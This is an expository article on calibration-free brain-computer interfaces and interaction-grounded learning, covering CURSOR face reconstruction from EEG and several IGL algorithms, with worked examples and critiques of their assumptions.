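Faster spellers make every key flicker with its own pattern. In *Exploring New Territory*, Thielen, Sosulski and Tangermann (2024) tested each of 20 keys as the possible target in recordings from 30 people. With half a minute of flickering per key, they identified the right key 89 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the method. Comparing averages would fail for two keys with exactly opposite patterns, because swapping "flash" and "no flash" reverses the difference between the averages without changing its size. The speller's designers had chosen patterns as dissimilar as possible.

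*Leveraging Foundation Models for Calibration-Free c-VEP BCIs* (2026) replaces the consistency test with a large pretrained network so, like the decoders trained on many people, it depends on new users resembling earlier ones. The method reached 68.8 per cent accuracy on one dataset, about the same as the original study achieved with calibration. On another, it reached 71.8 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent with calibration.

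### Looking for a face

An algorithm can test every goal when the options are 25 squares or the keys of a keyboard, but not when a person could be thinking of any face. (Interaction-grounded learning, covered in the next section, needs no list of goals.) *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents CURSOR, an algorithm that keeps the consistency test but replaces the two labels with a distance.

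A generative model represents each face as a list of 512 numbers, so the distance between any two faces can be measured. For any candidate face, CURSOR computes the distance to every face the person saw, then trains a regression to predict those distances from the EEG, using 203 numbers per response. The brain's response to a face depends partly on how far that face is from the target, so the regression should predict the distances better when the candidate is the target than when it is not.

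The size of the prediction error alone would be misleading. Take a candidate that is so unlike all the faces shown that its distances from them all lie between 98 and 102. Guessing 100 every time gives a tiny error without using the EEG at all. CURSOR therefore repeats the training with the EEG responses shuffled, so that they no longer belong to the right faces, and computes

score = error with shuffled EEG / error with real EEG

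Suppose the remote candidate has an error of 1 with both real and shuffled EEG, while the true target has an error of 8 with real EEG and 10 with shuffled EEG. The remote candidate has the smaller error, but it scores only 1 because shuffling the EEG doesn't change its error, while the true target scores 1.25.

The problem of opposite readings remains when using distances. If every face shown lies on a straight line between two candidates, its distance from one falls by as much as its distance from the other rises, so a regression can fit both equally well by reversing its signs. Faces away from the line distinguish the candidates because a face can be far from both, just as stopping in the middle of the row was wrong for both ends.

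Grizou and colleagues tested CURSOR on 9,234 pairs of faces and EEG responses from the 29 people described in the first section. In one test, it ranked 60 candidate faces, including the true target. The target ranked about 7th on average, compared with about 30th by chance. The top-ranked face was on average 2.9 units from the target, compared with about 21 units when the EEG was shuffled. In another test, CURSOR searched for the best face instead of choosing from a set. To make the search manageable, the researchers compressed the EEG to 20 numbers and the faces to 10. The search ended 0.93 units from the target on average, compared with more than 22 for the controls.

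Another 53 people took a test to find out what these distances mean to a human observer. Each saw a target face for 1.5 seconds and, after a pause, had to pick it out from a pair of faces shown for half a second. When the two faces were 1.6 units apart, people chose wrongly 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. The error rate fell to 38 per cent at 3.6 units and 4 per cent at 16.3 units. A face 0.93 units from the target should therefore be indistinguishable from it at a glance. However, half a second leaves little time to spot small differences, and the test used faces at set distances rather than the ones CURSOR produced, so it validated the scale more than CURSOR's output.

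A more serious limitation is that the researchers constructed the single-target datasets after the recording. The test needed many responses to the same target, but participants had kept different targets in mind at different times. So the researchers chose one target and, for each recorded response, generated a new face as far from that target as the original face had been from the participant's actual target. They then paired the recorded response with the new face. They made ten such datasets for each of 17 targets.

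Nobody had looked at these new faces while holding the chosen target in mind, so the construction assumes that the brain's response to a face depends only on the face's distance from the target. Real responses may also depend on whether a face is smiling or looks like a friend. In a real session, such effects would be tied to particular faces and could lead CURSOR towards the wrong one. In the constructed datasets they become noise, because the new faces match the originals only in their distance from the target.

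The construction may also have removed ties. In the original experiment, the faces related to each target lay along a single path away from it. Participants saw unrelated faces too, but if that path is nearly straight, its far end is a strong rival to the target. The new faces started from random points, so they lie in many directions from the target.

The datasets also combine responses from all 29 people, who contributed an average of 318 each. CURSOR needed about 2,000 responses to come within 5 units of the target, which one person could supply in about 17 minutes of uninterrupted viewing. Whether one person's responses would be good enough is untested, and so is live use. A live system would have to choose which faces to show without knowing anything about the target, whereas the datasets contained many faces close to it. When the researchers removed all faces within 10 units of the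 target, CURSOR still came within 5 units, but it failed when they removed more. They also warn that the brain's response may weaken as people see more faces.

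## Interaction-grounded learning: recovering a reward that is never observed

The consistency test relies on the person pursuing one goal for long enough to leave a record. Someone wearing a prosthetic arm wants a different movement every few seconds, so no single goal explains the record. In interaction-grounded learning (IGL), the machine instead looks for a policy, a single rule for all these moments. Xie, Langford, Mineiro and Momennejad, who introduced IGL in 2021, describe the difficulty as agreeing on a shared code, since the machine must infer what the person's reactions mean while the person is reacting to what it does.

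Learning proceeds in rounds. In each round, the machine observes a context *x*, such as a burst of muscle activity, and chooses an action *a* from a fixed set, such as ten possible movements. The action either succeeds or fails, which gives a latent reward *r* of 1 or 0. The machine receives only a feedback signal *y*, for example a second of EEG.

In this example the policy is also a kind of decoder. It decodes the wearer's command signals by turning bursts of muscle activity into movements, while the reward decoder *ψ* decodes the feedback signals. The gesture-controlled robot of Kim, Kirchner and colleagues had to learn only the policy, but an IGL program has to learn both.

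The value *V*(*π*) of a policy *π* is the proportion of rounds in which it succeeds. Its decoded value *V*(*π*, *ψ*) is the average output, between 0 and 1, of the reward decoder *ψ* while the machine follows that policy. The aim is to maximise *V*(*π*), but the machine can measure only the decoded value.

### Three assumptions

IGL requires some assumption. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) prove in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* that if an IGL algorithm succeeds in any environment without an assumption, it fails in another environment that produces the same observations. The 2021 paper makes three assumptions.

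The first is conditional independence. Once we know whether an action succeeded, the feedback must tell us nothing more about the context or the action:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *a*, *r*) = *p*(*y* | *r*)

A person satisfies this assumption if they say "dog" after every success and "cat" after every failure. They can sometimes mix up the words, as long as the mistakes are equally common whatever the machine did. The assumption fails if they say "cat" for a wrong turn and "fish" for a dropped cup, because the word then reveals which failure occurred. If the context includes the user's identity, the assumption also requires every user to share the same code. Later papers relax this restriction, most recently *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026).

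The second assumption, identifiability, is that the designer knows of a policy that performs badly enough to serve as a reference point. Choosing actions at random is often bad enough. The derivation below shows how badly the policy must perform.

The third is realisability, which requires the policies and decoders the program searches through to include a good policy and a decoder that can tell successes from failures. If the program considers only decoders that use the signal from a single electrode, and that signal carries no trace of the person's reaction, no amount of data will help.

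### How the decoded reward relates to the real one

Take any decoder *ψ*. Let *m*₁ be its average output after successes and *m*₀ its average output after failures. The difference,

Δ*ψ* = *m*₁ − *m*₀

is positive if the decoder reads the feedback the right way round, negative if it has the meanings reversed, and zero if it is useless.

A policy succeeds in a proportion *V*(*π*) of rounds and fails in the rest, so its decoded value is

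*V*(*π*, *ψ*) = *V*(*π*) × *m*₁ + (1 − *V*(*π*)) × *m*₀ = *m*₀ + *V*(*π*) × Δ*ψ*

Conditional independence guarantees that *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the same for every policy. Without it, one policy's failures could look different from another's, and each policy would need its own pair of averages.

The same equation holds for the bad policy. Subtracting it removes *m*₀:

*V*(*π*, *ψ*) − *V*(*π*_bad, *ψ*) = (*V*(*π*) − *V*(*π*_bad)) × Δ*ψ*

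The machine can measure the left-hand side, the decoded advantage over the bad policy. The right-hand side is the real advantage multiplied by the quality of the decoder. Xie, Langford and colleagues therefore search for the policy and decoder that together maximize the left-hand side.

Subtracting the bad policy's decoded value prevents a constant decoder from scoring well. A decoder that always outputs 1 gives every policy a perfect value, including the bad one, so its advantage is zero.

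### Why random actions must usually fail

The search can reach a high score in two ways because the product of two negative numbers is positive. It can pair a good policy with a correct decoder, or a policy worse than the bad one with a reversed decoder. The second pair corresponds to the machine in the lamp example that interprets every protest as approval.

Suppose there are ten actions, exactly one of which is right in each context. Random choice succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the best decoder averages 0.9 after successes and 0.1 after failures, so Δ*ψ* is 0.8. A policy that is always right then scores

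(1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72

Now reverse the decoder, so that Δ*ψ* is −0.8, and pair it with a policy that is always wrong:

(0 − 0.1) × (−0.8) = 0.08

The correct solution scores nine times as much as the reversed one because the score measures improvement over random choice. Each policy averages 0.9 through its own decoder. Random actions average 0.18 through the correct decoder, so the correct policy gains 0.72. Through the reversed decoder, random actions already average 0.82, and even a policy that always fails can gain only 0.08.

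With fewer actions the gap narrows:

| Number of actions | Random success rate | Score of the correct solution | Score of the inverted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With two actions, the scores are equal, so the learner cannot identify the code. The lamp is an example, because switching it at random is right half the time.

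If random actions usually succeed, the method picks the wrong solution by a wide margin. Suppose eight of the ten actions are acceptable. The correct solution then scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the inverted one scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. More generally, the reference policy has to succeed less than half the time for the correct solution to score higher, assuming that the best policy always succeeds, the worst always fails and every decoder has an inverted counterpart.

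Suppose the lamp has a dial with ten brightness levels. The machine sets the dial at random and records sound A after level 7 and sound B after every other level. This record fits two explanations. The person may want only level 7 and use A to mean yes, or may be happy with every level except 7 and use A to mean no. The machine chooses the first because it assumes that most settings won't satisfy the person, so the rarer sound must mean yes.

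This is often reasonable, since most random movements of a prosthetic arm will be wrong, and so will most random guesses at the letter someone wants to type. It is less reasonable when the machine is already fairly good or the person is content with most of what it does. A different reference policy can sometimes help. If a hand can only open or close, and its designer knows wearers want it to open in only 20 per cent of rounds, then "always open" is a suitable bad policy even though random choice is not. The correct solution scores 0.64 against it and the inverted one 0.16. But this knowledge about wearers, too, has to come from somewhere other than the feedback.

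### The E2G algorithm

E2G, an algorithm by Xie, Langford and colleagues, has to balance exploration (trying actions to learn how the person reacts) against exploitation (using what it has learned).

In exploratory rounds the machine acts at random and stores the context, the action and the feedback. The program can use this log to score any policy, including ones the machine has never followed. To score a policy, it finds the rounds in which the random action matched the policy's choice. It averages the decoder's output over those rounds and subtracts the average over the whole log, which is the decoded value of acting at random.

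In a log of 1,000 rounds with ten actions, a perfect policy agrees with the random choice in about 100 rounds, all of them successes, so a decoder with the averages above gives those rounds an average of 0.9. The whole log contains about 100 successes and 900 failures, so its average is 0.18. The difference is the 0.72 calculated earlier. The program searches for the policy and decoder that maximize this difference, then uses that policy in its exploitation rounds.

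The program can search for a policy and a decoder by alternating between them. With the decoder fixed, finding the best policy is an ordinary contextual bandit problem with *ψ*(*y*) as the reward. The program then fixes the policy and adjusts the decoder. With this shortcut, a program that starts on the inverted side can stay there, because the best policy for a reversed decoder is one that is always wrong, and the best decoder for that policy is again the reversed one. The program therefore needs to try the opposite start as well and keep whichever result scores higher.

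The guarantee depends on how accurately we can estimate the scores from the log. If every estimate is within 0.02 of the truth, the pair with the highest estimated score has a true score of at least 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68. That is far above 0.08, so the decoder must be the right way round. Since no decoder in the example has a Δ*ψ* above 0.8, the policy must beat random choice by at least 0.68 / 0.8 = 0.85, so it succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time.

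Xie, Langford and colleagues use this reasoning to bound the machine's *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with always following the best policy it could have chosen. The regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

A rough calculation, ignoring constants, shows why. If the machine explores for *N* rounds out of *T*, it may lose up to *N* rewards while exploring. Its estimates are then off by about 1/√*N*, and it loses about that much reward in every later round, so the total loss is around *N* + *T*/√*N*. Exploring for *T*^(2/3) rounds roughly balances the two parts. Over a million rounds, the machine explores for 10,000 and then loses about 1 per cent of the reward in each later round, which brings the total loss to about 2 per cent of the possible reward. Over 1,000 rounds, the total loss is closer to 20 per cent.

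These quantities are large for a person wearing electrodes. With ten actions, only one exploratory round in ten matches the action a particular policy would choose and so provides information about that policy. Estimating even one policy's decoded value to within 0.02, with 95 per cent confidence, can take 2,500 matching rounds, or 25,000 rounds in total. At the three-second pace of the live consistency tests, this would take almost 21 hours. Those tests needed only minutes, but they had a short list of goals and a person who stuck to one of them. Searching through many policies and decoders takes even more data, because a wrong pair may score well by luck. This requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

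### A test with handwritten digits

The experiment in the 2021 paper used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The context was a picture of a digit, and the action was a guess from 0 to 9. The feedback was the uninterpreted picture from the first section, a handwritten 1 for a right guess or a handwritten 0 for a wrong one.

| What the program learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct digit for each picture | 90.6% |
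| The reward for its own guess | 85.6% |
| An uninterpreted picture after its own guess | 82.2% |

Modern networks recognise more than 99 per cent of these digits, so the accuracies here are mainly useful for comparing the rows with each other. The program's accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points when it learned only about its own guesses, and by another 3.4 when it also had to work out what the feedback meant. Under these conditions, most of the accuracy lost without labels came from having to try actions out, and less came from not knowing the code.

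The conditions were ideal, though. The feedback was images of digits, not human signals, and the researchers' software generated it from the reward alone, which guaranteed conditional independence. The ten digits were also equally common, so random guesses failed 90 per cent of the time. The result confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not that a person's reactions satisfy them. Pictures of zeros and ones are also much easier to tell apart than single EEG responses.

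### Why sorting the feedback is not enough

A simpler method might have done just as well on these pictures. Zeros and ones look different, so a clustering program, which groups similar items, could probably have separated them without using the contexts or the guesses. Since random guesses mostly fail, the smaller group would be the successes.

Xie, Langford and colleagues prove that clustering the feedback alone can fail. Suppose a person can make ten sounds. One means success, and after a failure the person makes one of the other nine at random. If the machine chooses randomly among ten actions, one of which is correct, it succeeds a tenth of the time, so it hears the success sound a tenth of the time. Each of the other nine sounds makes up a ninth of the remaining 90 per cent, which is also a tenth. All ten sounds are equally common whichever one means success, so the machine cannot identify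 it from the sounds alone.

A program that looks only at the sounds therefore receives the same data in all ten cases and has to settle on the same decoder. Let *ψ*ₖ be that decoder's output for sound *k*. If *k* is the success sound, then

Δ*ψ* = *ψ*ₖ − (the average of the other nine outputs)

Summed over the ten possible values of *k*, this comes to exactly zero, because each output appears once with a plus sign and nine times with a minus sign and a weight of one ninth. Any decoder chosen from the sounds alone is therefore useless on average, and if it reads the sounds correctly for some values of *k*, it must read them backwards for others.

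The IGL score succeeds on the same problem because it uses the contexts and actions. If sound 4 means success, it comes after the right action in every context and never after a wrong one, so a policy can learn to produce it. A decoder that outputs 1 for sound 4 reaches a score of 0.9. A decoder that outputs 1 for sound 7 reaches at most 0.011, because even a policy that always fails produces sound 7 in only one round out of nine.

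The largest differences between stretches of EEG often come from blinks, movement or drowsiness. A clustering program would find these differences first, so a clear split into two groups is not evidence that the groups represent approval and disapproval.

### Brain signals reveal more than success or failure

Xie, Langford and colleagues motivate IGL with neural interfaces but doubt that EEG satisfies conditional independence. In a follow-up, Xie, Saran and colleagues, several of whom worked on the first paper, call the assumption "unnatural" for many such settings. A person judging a machine's action usually also sees or feels it, and the recording contains both the judgment and the perception.

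A small leak of this kind can defeat the method. Suppose the machine answers by lighting up one of ten squares on a screen, and square 3 evokes a distinctive visual response. A decoder that detects this response outputs 1 after square 3 and 0 after all the others. If the policy always lights up square 3, the decoded advantage over random choice is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while the correct solution scores only 0.72. The machine would therefore keep choosing square 3 and be right one time in ten, even though its decoded reward would be 1 every time.

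Reactions to failure also vary with the kind of failure. Spüler and Niethammer (2015), in *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, recorded EEG from ten people who steered a cursor between falling blocks. Sometimes the cursor hit a block, and sometimes the software turned it 45, 90 or 180 degrees off course for two seconds. A classifier distinguished responses to the two kinds of error with 75.5 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Eye movements alone gave about 56 per cent and thumb movements alone about 55, so these movements probably don't explain most of the difference.

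If both events count as failures, this breaks the assumption and would also bias what a machine learns. Spüler and Niethammer's classifiers separated collisions from error-free moments with up to 75.6 per cent accuracy, but separated veering from error-free moments with at most 66.0 per cent. A machine trained on such a signal could raise its decoded reward by replacing easily detected errors with ones that are harder to detect, without making fewer errors.

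In the same experiment, the classifiers could not determine how far the cursor had veered, with accuracies between 47.1 and 50.5 per cent. This result is more favourable to IGL because, at least for this kind of error, the detectable part of the response behaved much like the binary signal that IGL assumes. A larger study or a better classifier might still find a difference.

EEG recordings also contain information that has nothing to do with the brain. For *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues put electrode caps on ten watermelons and recorded each for more than an hour. They then labelled the recordings as if each watermelon had been shown pictures from 40 categories, with each block containing 50 half-second pictures from a single category. A simple neural network identified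 the category with 88.8 per cent accuracy, where chance is 2.5 per cent.

Recordings made close together resemble each other because the electrical properties of the set-up change slowly. The training data included other samples from every block, so the network only had to recognise the block. The researchers repeated the exercise with the layout of an emotion-recognition experiment, where several blocks share a label. Accuracy was 88.7 per cent when samples from the same block appeared in both training and test data, and 24.7 per cent, about chance, when the test data came from blocks not used in training.

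Researchers disagree about how far this explains published results from people. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) accepts that slow drift can inflate a classifier's accuracy, but rejects the claim that such classifiers detect only drift. It attributes the worst cases to faulty experimental procedures and inattentive participants.

For IGL, the danger depends on when the machine collects its data. The machine might act at random for the first ten minutes, follow a new policy for the next ten, and compare the feedback from the two periods. A decoder that detects "late in the session" would then output 0 for the random actions and 1 for the new policy. The decoded advantage would be 1, the highest possible, even if the signal came from a watermelon instead of a person. Scoring every policy on one log of random actions largely avoids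 this. The random choice in each round is independent of the time, so the rounds that agree with a given policy are spread across the whole session and the drift affects both averages alike. Randomisation does not protect against the distinctive response to square 3, because the action itself causes that response.

### Subtracting known influences

Xie, Langford and colleagues propose using regression to remove such influences before learning begins. They cite Momennejad and Haynes (2013) as a precedent for separating overlapping influences on brain signals. That paper, *Encoding of Prospective Tasks in the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, is a study of how the brain stores intentions for later.

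*Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* shows what this involves with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic field. The researchers fitted a linear regression for each sensor at each moment up to 900 milliseconds after a stimulus, predicting the signal from eight features of the stimulus, such as average brightness. They subtracted the prediction and trained their decoder on the remainder.

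Suppose that in the ten-square example one electrode records 2 units after a success, an extra 5 whenever square 3 lights up, and some noise. The machine lights squares at random, and each is right a tenth of the time. The average recording is then 5.2 after square 3 and 0.2 after any other square. Subtracting each square's average from its recordings leaves, on average, 1.8 after a success and −0.2 after a failure for every square. This removes the effect of square 3 and keeps the 2-unit difference between success and failure.

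The subtraction worked because square 3 added a fixed amount to the signal. If square 3 instead pushed the signal up by 5 half the time and down by 5 the other half, the signal's average would not change and there would be nothing to subtract. A decoder that responds to large swings in either direction would still detect square 3's influence. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives a similar example, in which two variables are uncorrelated after regression but remain dependent because a third variable sets the size of the swings in both.

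Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, found in real and simulated data that machine-learning models picked up confounding information that regression on each input had failed to remove. A more flexible reward decoder is more likely to find this remaining information.

A more flexible regression creates a different problem in IGL, because the reward itself depends on the context and the action. If the person always wants the same square in a given context, a regression that predicts the feedback from context and action can also predict the reaction to success, and subtracting the prediction leaves only noise. The designer has to remove the effect of the square but keep the effect of its being the right one, which requires knowing in advance what form each effect takes.

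The regression also has to be done separately on each set of training data. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* reports that regression could otherwise push a decoder's accuracy below chance. This bias disappeared when the researchers repeated the regression within every round of cross-validation.

Regression therefore works well for simple influences that the designer can list, such as the brightness of a display, but poorly for influences nobody has thought of or for a reaction whose character depends on the kind of mistake. Xie, Langford and colleagues' doubt about EEG seems better supported than their solution to it.

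A researcher can partly test whether the remedy has worked in a particular case. Shah and Peters prove that no test of conditional independence can be both valid and useful for every distribution when the variable being held fixed is continuous. The IGL reward avoids this obstacle because it takes only two values, so a researcher can examine successes and failures separately. Doing so requires knowing which rounds were successes, so the researcher would have to tell some participants what to want and collect their responses to known failures. The assumption is false if a classifier can predict from the EEG in those rounds which action the machine took.

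A cruder check needs no labels. Dinga and colleagues recommend examining a model's predictions for unwanted influences instead of relying on cleaned inputs, and one can do the same with a reward decoder. If the machine acts at random and each of the ten squares is right equally often, a valid decoder's average output should be about the same after every square (0.18 in the example). The decoder that detects square 3 would fail this check because it averages 1 after that square and 0 after the others.

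## When feedback depends on the machine's action or on the person

A person thinks of 7, 8 or 9. A machine records their brain activity, guesses the number and shows its guess on a screen, and the person judges whether the guess is right. The brain signal that follows mixes the response to the number shown with the response to a match or mismatch. Xie, Saran and colleagues use this task to show what goes wrong with the original version of IGL, which assumes that the feedback carries information only about the reward.

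### Why the original method fails

A small example from the same paper replaces the brain signal with arithmetic. The context is a number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the right action is the one with the same number. The feedback is

*y* = (*a* + *r*) mod 10

where *a* is the number of the action, *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. After action 4, a signal of 5 means yes. After action 5, the same signal means no.

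The original method searches for the policy and decoder with the largest decoded advantage over random choice, and its decoder receives only the signal. A policy that is always right produces each of the ten signals a tenth of the time, as does random choice, so the perfect policy scores 0 with every decoder. A policy that always chooses action 1 is wrong in nine contexts out of ten, so it produces signal 1 in 90 per cent of rounds. If the decoder outputs 1 only for that signal, its output averages 0.9 under this policy and 0.1 under random choice, which gives a score of 0.8. The method therefore ranks this policy above the perfect one, because the decoder treats the policy's errors as successes.

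The published calculation mistakenly pairs the constant policy with a decoder for the signal 2 and gives a score of 0.9. Under the stated rule, that decoder scores 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Using the decoder for the signal 1 instead corrects the example, and the conclusion still holds.

A decoder that also receives the action can easily read this code by checking whether the signal is one higher than the action. The action is always available, because the machine chose it. But the machine still has to learn what each signal means after each action.

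### A separate decoder for each action

Xie, Saran and colleagues propose action-inclusive IGL as the remedy. It assumes that once we know both the reward and the action, the feedback gives no further information about the context. For example, seeing the machine guess 8 can affect the person's brain signal in any way, but when that guess is wrong, the signal must not depend on whether the person was thinking of 7 or 9.

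The program learns from one action at a time, for example using only the rounds in which the machine guessed 8. A predictor *f* estimates whether 8 is right from the context (the recording made while the person imagined the number), and a decoder *ψ* estimates the same thing from the feedback. If both work, their outputs agree, but two functions that always output 0 also agree perfectly. The program therefore also pairs each context with the feedback from another of these rounds, and searches for functions that agree on the real pairs and disagree on the shuffled ones. This is a form of *contrastive learning*.

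Apart from a constant factor, the quantity it maximises is the covariance of the two outputs. Under the assumption above,

covariance = *q*(1 − *q*) × (*f*₁ − *f*₀) × (*ψ*₁ − *ψ*₀)

where *q* is the proportion of these rounds in which 8 was right, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark average outputs after successes and failures. With three equally common numbers, *q* is 1/3 and a perfect pair of functions reaches 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. A constant function gives 0. If both functions are reversed, though, the two minus signs cancel and the pair also reaches 0.22, just as reversing both the goal and the code left every sound from the lamp unchanged.

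Each action has its own decoder, and any of them may have right and wrong swapped, so there are 8 possible combinations with three numbers and 1,024 with ten. To choose among them, the designer needs a baseline policy for each action that is known to be either wrong or right more than half the time when it takes that action. Random guessing often works. With three numbers, a random guess of the number 8 should be right a third of the time, so if the decoder for 8 averages 2/3 over those rounds, the program reverses it. Once every decoder is the right way round, the task becomes an ordinary contextual bandit problem.

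This condition is stricter than the original one, which applied only to the average over all actions. Suppose the person thinks of 7 in 60 per cent of rounds. Random guessing succeeds only a third of the time overall, but a guess of 7 succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A program that assumes a guess of any number usually fails would reverse a correct decoder for 7, and would learn to avoid 7 whenever the person is thinking of it.

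Learning each action separately also takes more data. The paper's upper bound on the number of rounds needed grows with the cube of the number of actions, other things being equal, so the bound for ten actions is about 37 times the bound for three. The researchers describe conditions under which the bound improves.

### Simulated brains and 271 datasets

Xie, Saran and colleagues tested the method on the number-guessing task using simulated data, without human participants. A simulator based on real fMRI recordings generated 666 trials, with 64 measurements of activity in the parietal cortex, a region that earlier studies had linked to both processing numbers and noticing mismatches. The researchers used the simulated response to imagining the number as the context and a weighted average of the responses to seeing and judging the guess as the feedback.

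| Noise in the feedback | Original IGL | Action-inclusive IGL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32.6% correct | 89.1% correct |
| 5% | 33.8% | 76.6% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 64.3% |

Guessing gives 33.3 per cent, so the original method learned nothing. The new one learned to separate the judgement from the sight of the number, though its accuracy fell by 25 percentage points as the noise rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

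The simulation also let the imagined number affect the feedback only through the judgement, but in a real brain it may affect the feedback in other ways. Someone comparing an 8 on the screen with an imagined 7 has to keep the 7 in mind, and the recording could pick up the activity that represents it. The slow blood response from imagining the 7 could also carry over into the recording. In either case, the feedback would depend on the context in a way that action-inclusive IGL does not allow.

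For a broader test, the researchers turned 271 classification datasets into guessing games. The feedback was a pair of numbers, the action and the reward, so a decoder only had to learn that the second number was the one that mattered. They used only datasets with at least three classes and no class making up more than half the examples, so that random guessing could serve as the bad baseline.

| Method | Average accuracy, all 271 datasets | Average accuracy, 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples |
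|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit that observes the reward | 58.0% | 58.4% |
| Action-inclusive IGL | 35.7% | 50.1% |
| Always choosing the most common class | 25.3% | 22.6% |
| Original IGL | 15.7% | 11.9% |

Not observing the reward reduced performance modestly on the large datasets but severely over the whole collection, even with feedback this easy to decode. The weaker overall result is more relevant to a brain-computer interface, because a person wearing electrodes will not supply 70,000 reactions.

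### Choosing a decoder by how much the feedback still reveals

Feedback may also satisfy the original assumption most of the time and break it now and then. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, turn the assumption into a target for the decoder. They use mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells us about another, which is zero exactly when the two are independent. Their program looks for the decoder that minimises

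*I*(feedback; context and action | decoded reward) − *β* × *I*(context and action; decoded reward)

The first term is small if the feedback reveals little about the context or the action beyond what the decoded reward already reveals. The second term, weighted by *β*, favours decoders whose output depends on the context and the action, as real success does. This makes the decoder less likely to fit noise in the feedback. Reversing a decoder changes neither term, so the program compares the two versions and keeps the one that gives the data-collecting policy an average reward below 0.5. The method therefore still relies on that policy being bad.

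Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with handwritten digits and replaced 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the feedback pictures with misleading ones. In one version, the replacement showed a digit three higher than the guess after a success and three lower after a failure. A 1 could then mean yes after a guess of 8 or no after a guess of 4. Replacing 10 per cent of the pictures lowered average accuracy from 82 per cent to between 65 and 74 per cent, depending on the kind of replacement. The original algorithm matched the new one on clean feedback but did worse in every noisy condition.

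Results varied widely between runs in those noisy conditions, with standard deviations of 10 to 16 percentage points. The second term was essential even with clean feedback, where removing it reduced accuracy to 56 per cent. Accuracy also fell, to 63 per cent, when the decoder received the context and action as well as the feedback, probably because the extra inputs gave it more ways to satisfy the formula without finding the reward.

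This approach suits occasional contamination. But in the mod 10 example, anyone who knows the reward can always work out the action from the signal, so the correct decoder would score badly on the first term.

### People with different codes

All the IGL methods described so far require everyone to share a code. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, study systems that recommend news or pictures, and doubt that users share a code even for something as simple as a click. They cite one study in which older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones, and another in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15 per cent of the time.

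Their method, IGL-P, lets each person have a code of their own, as long as that person uses it in the same way for every action:

| Method | What the feedback may depend on besides the reward | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Original IGL | Nothing | One code for all people and actions |
| Action-inclusive IGL | The action | Each action's code, across people and situations |
| IGL-P | The person and the situation | Each person's code in a given situation, across actions |

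None of these covers a group of people who each react in their own way to seeing each action. Maghakian and colleagues call the fully general case intractable, though they suspect a restricted version could be solved. The action-inclusive version may be enough for a prosthetic arm with a single wearer, because the program can learn from that person alone.

### Working out the action from the reaction

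In robotics and animation, *inverse kinematics* means working backwards from a result, such as the position of a hand, to the movement that produced it. IGL-P similarly trains a classifier to predict which action the machine took, given the context and the feedback. The machine already has a record of the action, but the classifier's confidence reveals the reward. If a person's reaction depends only on whether the action succeeded, the reaction can help to identify the action only by indicating success or failure.

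Suppose there are ten actions, one of them right, and the machine chooses at random. Before the feedback arrives, each action has a probability of 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives:

| | Probability of the right action | Probability of each other action |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After the reaction to a success | 1 | 0 |
| After the reaction to a failure | 0 | 0.11 |

Success identifies the right action, while failure spreads the probability over the other nine. If a person says "dog" after successes and "cat" after failures, then in rounds where the right action was number 4, "dog" always follows action 4 and "cat" follows all the others. The classifier learns this pattern without any information about what the words mean. It can also learn the reverse pattern for someone who uses the words the other way round, because its input identifies the speaker.

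More generally, let *f*(*x*, *a*) be the chance that action *a* succeeds in context *x*, let *K* be the number of actions, and let *S* be the sum of *f*(*x*, *a*) over all of them. After a random choice, the probability of action *a* is

*f*(*x*, *a*) / *S* after a success, and (1 − *f*(*x*, *a*)) / (*K* − *S*) after a failure.

If random actions succeed less than half the time, *S* is below *K*/2, and the second expression is less than 2/*K*. A failure therefore never raises an action's probability above twice its prior value. So IGL-P counts a round as a success when the classifier gives the machine's actual action more than twice its prior probability.

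The rule is better than looking for rare reactions. If the person coughs once in a while regardless of what the machine does, the cough leaves the probability of every action at 0.1, and the program ignores it. But with the lamp, the rule never counts anything as a success. Each sound identifies one of the two actions with certainty, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 1. That is exactly twice the prior, and the rule requires more than that. The rule also fails if eight of the ten actions are acceptable. A success then raises each of those eight only to 0.125, while a failure raises each of the other two to 0.5, so the program would count the failures as successes.

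Feedback that reveals the action is even more damaging. In the number-guessing task, if a classifier can recognise from the brain signal which number was on the screen, it will predict the machine's guess with near certainty after every round, and IGL-P would label every guess as right.

### Likes, dislikes and indifference

Users of a recommendation system ignore most of what they see, so dislikes are about as rare as likes. Dislikes also depend just as much on the content, so the rule cannot distinguish the two. When Maghakian and colleagues tried a version with only two levels of reward on real data, it sometimes promoted content that people disliked. They added a third level, so that a reaction can mean satisfaction, indifference or dissatisfaction. They also supplied part of the code by hand, specifying in advance that one signal, such as a press of the dislike button, is always negative.

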